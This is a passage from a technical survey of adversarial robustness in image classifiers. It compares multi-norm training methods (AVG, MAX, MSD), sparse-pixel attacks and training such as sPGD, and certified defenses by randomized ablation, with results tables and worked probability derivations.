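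- Average training (AVG) runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on all three altered images.
- Worst-case training (MAX) also runs all three attacks but trains only on the altered image with the highest loss.

Both methods run each attack to the end before comparing or combining the results. The third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes the comparison at every step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
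2. Make three candidates from it. The l-infinity step moves every value by the same amount, the l2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, and the l1 step moves a few values with the largest gradients.
3. Return each candidate to the allowed set for its norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

Suppose the candidates have losses of 1.3 for l-infinity, 1.6 for l2 and 1.5 for l1. MSD keeps the l2 candidate, which has the highest loss, and all three candidates of the next step start from it. The attack can begin with a faint change to the whole image and finish with larger changes to a few values. The final perturbation always lies within the limit for at least one norm.

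On CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column counts an image only if the classifier still labelled it correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
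| l1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD had the best combined score, 47.0%. AVG did slightly better against l2 and l1 attacks, but its l-infinity accuracy was 5.5 points lower. The l-infinity-trained model was the most accurate against l-infinity attacks, but it beat MSD by only 2.7 points there, and MSD was much more accurate against l1 attacks.

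MSD also had the highest robust accuracy on MNIST, with 58.4% against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. Whether MAX or AVG does better therefore depends on the dataset. MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over training settings on MNIST, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of MAX runs exceeded 40%.

Croce and Hein found that l1-AutoAttack lowers MSD's l1 accuracy from the reported 53.0% to 46.5%, and AVG's from 54.0% to 46.8%. MSD's accuracy against all three norms can't exceed its accuracy against l1 alone, so its reported combined accuracy of 47.0% must also be slightly too high. This correction is small compared with the 31 points that separated MSD from the l-infinity-trained model in the original combined scores, so training on several norms still appears to help.

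AVG and the l1-trained model that fell to 7.9% both used l1 PGD during training, but AVG kept far more l1 accuracy. The l-infinity and l2 attacks in AVG's training probably helped by exposing the network to changes spread over many values, which l1 PGD alone had not done.

### Training with l1-APGD

Croce and Hein also varied the training attack, using ten steps of l1-APGD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at l1 radius 12. The model classified 87.1% of clean images correctly, and 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. That is five points more than MSD on clean images and 14 points more under l1 attack. At the smaller radius of 8, it classified 70.6% correctly under attack, compared with 58.2% for MSD. MSD was also trained against attacks in two other norms, so the comparison isn't on equal terms.

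They attribute the success to l1-APGD varying the sparsity of its perturbations, whereas standard l1 PGD changes roughly the same number of values in every attack. In a ten-step attack, l1-APGD recalculates this number after every step, so a single attack can pass through many levels of sparsity, from widely spread changes to concentrated ones.

Croce and Hein left a thorough test of this hypothesis to later work. l1-APGD also projects perturbations more exactly and adapts its step size, and either difference might help. A good test would change only how much the sparsity varies.

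The model shows slight signs of having adapted to its training attack. Five attacks from outside l1-AutoAttack together lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, 0.6 points below its l1-AutoAttack score. The model trained on l1 PGD lost far more accuracy.

Five years later, the model is still used as a reference. Shirian and colleagues chose it as their l1-trained test model in October 2026, alongside MSD. It correctly labelled 8,706 of the 10,000 clean test images, and MSD correctly labelled 8,174. A better l1 result at radius 12 may exist, but researchers seem to have moved on to training against several norms or directly against l0 attacks.

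*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains against several norms by picking one at random for each batch of training images and attacking the batch with APGD in that norm. This requires only one attack per batch, whereas AVG and MAX require one per norm for each batch.

### Training against changes to a few pixels

Training against l0 attacks protects classifiers much better against few-pixel changes than training against attacks in any other single norm. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) compared CIFAR-10 models under sparse-AutoAttack, with up to 20 pixels changed per image. The last two rows of the table come from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which used the same test.

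| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 20 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity, four models | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
| l2, four models | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| l1, two models | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| l0 with PGD₀, two models | 77.5–90.0 | 2.4–4.5 |
| l0 with sPGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| l0 with sPGD (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 61.7 |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, 20 steps | 82.2 | 65.5 |
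| The same with 1 step | 82.5 | 63.0 |

Among the models trained in other norms, the l1-trained ones did best, though changing 20 pixels can go well beyond the l1 radius of 12 used in their training. For example, turning 20 mid-grey colour pixels black or white changes 60 values by half the range each, for an l1 size of 30.

Robustness can depend heavily on the attack used in training. One network trained with PGD₀ kept 56.0% accuracy under PGD₀ but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack. The PGD₀-trained networks used the same training recipe as Croce's l0-trained network, which had kept 46% accuracy with up to ten changed pixels in the weaker tests of 2019. Much of the robustness measured in 2019 may therefore have been due to the weakness of the attacks.

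sPGD works better in training because it finds strong sparse perturbations in only 20 steps. Zhong and Liu also let it change more pixels during training than at test time, up to 120 on CIFAR-10. Their best version, sTRADES, rewards the network for making similar predictions on the clean and altered images, as well as for labelling the clean image correctly.

Shortening the training attack to one step saves time but can cause catastrophic overfitting. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, a network trained this way correctly labelled 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by its one-step training attack, but its accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 0%.

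Adding soft labels and random noise largely fixed this. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a list of probabilities based on the network's earlier predictions, which makes the training loss smoother. Random noise on the training images alters more pixels than the one-step attack would choose. For the sTRADES version, soft labels raised robust accuracy from 31.0% to 61.4%, and adding noise raised it to 63.0%. Training took 50 minutes, compared with over five hours for the 20-step version.

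The 65.5% in the table appears to be the best published result for this test. Compared with plain sTRADES, the model that achieved it gains less than four points of robust accuracy and loses more than seven points of accuracy on clean images. A user who expects few attacks may prefer the older model.

None of these results measures l1 robustness, which also requires a network to withstand slight changes to thousands of values.

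### Randomized ablation

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, but randomized ablation gives a lower bound for l0 attacks. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an image, each keeping only k of the d pixels, chosen at random. A network classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

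The input must show which pixels are missing. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi represent a pixel of value s by the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). They represent a missing pixel by (0, 0), which matches no shade, and train the network on images with missing pixels.

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to a copy of the original image, so its label can't change. The chance of this follows from counting:

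1. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d.
2. If the copy must avoid the r altered pixels, only d − r pixels are available, which leaves C(d − r, k) ways.
3. The chance that a copy avoids them all is therefore C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).
4. The chance that it includes at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With k = 45 and r = 8, the ratio in step 3 simplifies to a product of eight fractions:

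(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

So Δ is about 0.38, and the attacker can influence at most 38% of the copies. In the worst case, all of these had voted for the correct label and now vote for the same wrong one. If more than 88% of the original copies voted for the correct label, more than 50% still do, and the result can't change. The guarantee is

share of votes for the top label − Δ > 0.5.

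The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the r pixels or what values the attacker gives them. It requires only that the network label enough of the copies correctly.

The C(784, 45) copies are too many to classify, so Levine and Feizi calculate a lower limit for the share of votes from a random sample of 10,000. The guarantee for each image then holds with 95% confidence. A larger sample would allow more confidence but require more computation, and 10,000 network evaluations per image is already a lot for practical use.

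When k is small, each copy keeps few pixels, so the attacker influences few copies, but the network often can't recognise the digit. With k = 20, the method labels 90.3% of MNIST images correctly and has a median guarantee of three pixels. With k = 100, accuracy rises to 98.8%, but the median guarantee is only four pixels. The highest median guarantee is eight pixels, at k = 40 and k = 45. With k = 45, the formula can't guarantee more than 11 pixels even if all the copies agree, because Δ exceeds 0.5 at r = 12.

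### How large the guarantees are

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's best median guarantees. A colour pixel counts as one change even if the attacker alters all three of its values. Misclassified images count as having no guarantee.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
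| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

On a black-and-white MNIST image, salt-and-pepper noise at 2% density changes about eight pixels on average. The classifier therefore provably withstands noise of roughly that density on at least half of the test images, even if an attacker chooses which eight pixels to change. Obtaining this guarantee lowers accuracy slightly on MNIST but by about 15 points on each of the other two datasets.

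Levine and Feizi also ran the Pointwise Attack ten times on each of 275 MNIST images. It had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the true median distance for these images probably lies between 8 and 31. They present 31 as an improvement on the ABS models, for which they quote medians of 16.5 and 22. But Schott and colleagues' results for the same attack give 22 for ABS and 36.5 for Binary ABS, which would put Binary ABS ahead.

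Marking the missing pixels proved important. A method from the same year instead replaced them with random values, much as impulse noise does, so its network gets no indication of which pixels are original. Its median guarantees were four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi estimate that, for an ImageNet-sized image and a guarantee of one pixel, their copies retain about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for the noisy copies.

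The guarantees shrink quickly as the number of altered pixels grows. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied randomized ablation to attacks on 25 pixels. At the best setting for each dataset, it could guarantee the correct label for only 7.6% of MNIST images and 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images. This is because the share of copies that must agree rises with k. With k = 25 on CIFAR-10, Δ is about 0.46, so more than 96% of the copies must agree. With k = 50, Δ rises to 0.72, and no guarantee is possible.

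*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces a classifier called Box-NN and compares it with randomized ablation on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. It plots the share of images with a guarantee at each number of altered pixels, because the median describes only one point on that curve.

A wide gap remains between what researchers can prove and what trained networks withstand in tests. On CIFAR-10, sPGD training kept up to 65.5% accuracy against 20-pixel attacks, while randomized ablation could guarantee robustness to changes of up to seven pixels on only about half of the images. A better attack could lower the sPGD figure, but the ablation guarantee holds against any attack within its pixel limit, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

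### Guarantees for the l1 norm

An l0 guarantee does not imply even a small l1 guarantee. If an attacker changes every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.001, the l1 size is only 0.78, but every copy in randomized ablation includes altered pixels, so Δ is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. An l1 guarantee does imply an l0 guarantee when pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a guarantee at l1 radius 8 would cover any change to eight values.

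Methods for l1 guarantees add random noise to every value instead of dropping pixels. The network again classifies many copies and takes a vote. Levine and Feizi explain that if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, most noisy copies are almost equally likely to have come from the original or the altered image, so the vote can shift only slightly.

Uniform noise gives a simple example. Suppose each value moves by an independent random amount between −w and w. If the attacker shifts one value by δ, the old and new ranges of noisy values each have width 2w and overlap except for a share |δ|/(2w). Across all the values, the missing shares add up to at most the l1 size of the perturbation divided by 2w. This plays the same role as Δ in randomized ablation, so the guaranteed l1 radius is

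2w × (share of votes for the top label − 0.5).

In l1 distance, 12 changes of 1 count the same as 3,060 changes of 1/255, so the guarantee covers both sparse and spread perturbations. But it requires a lot of noise. If w is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, the guaranteed radius is 0.4, which is less than one full flip from black to white. To guarantee the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, w would have to be at least 12, even with a unanimous vote. Each value would then move by up to 12 times the full range from black to white, and the noise would hide the picture. Other kinds of noise lead to other formulas, but this example shows why it is much harder to prove robustness for the whole l1 threat model than for a few altered pixels.
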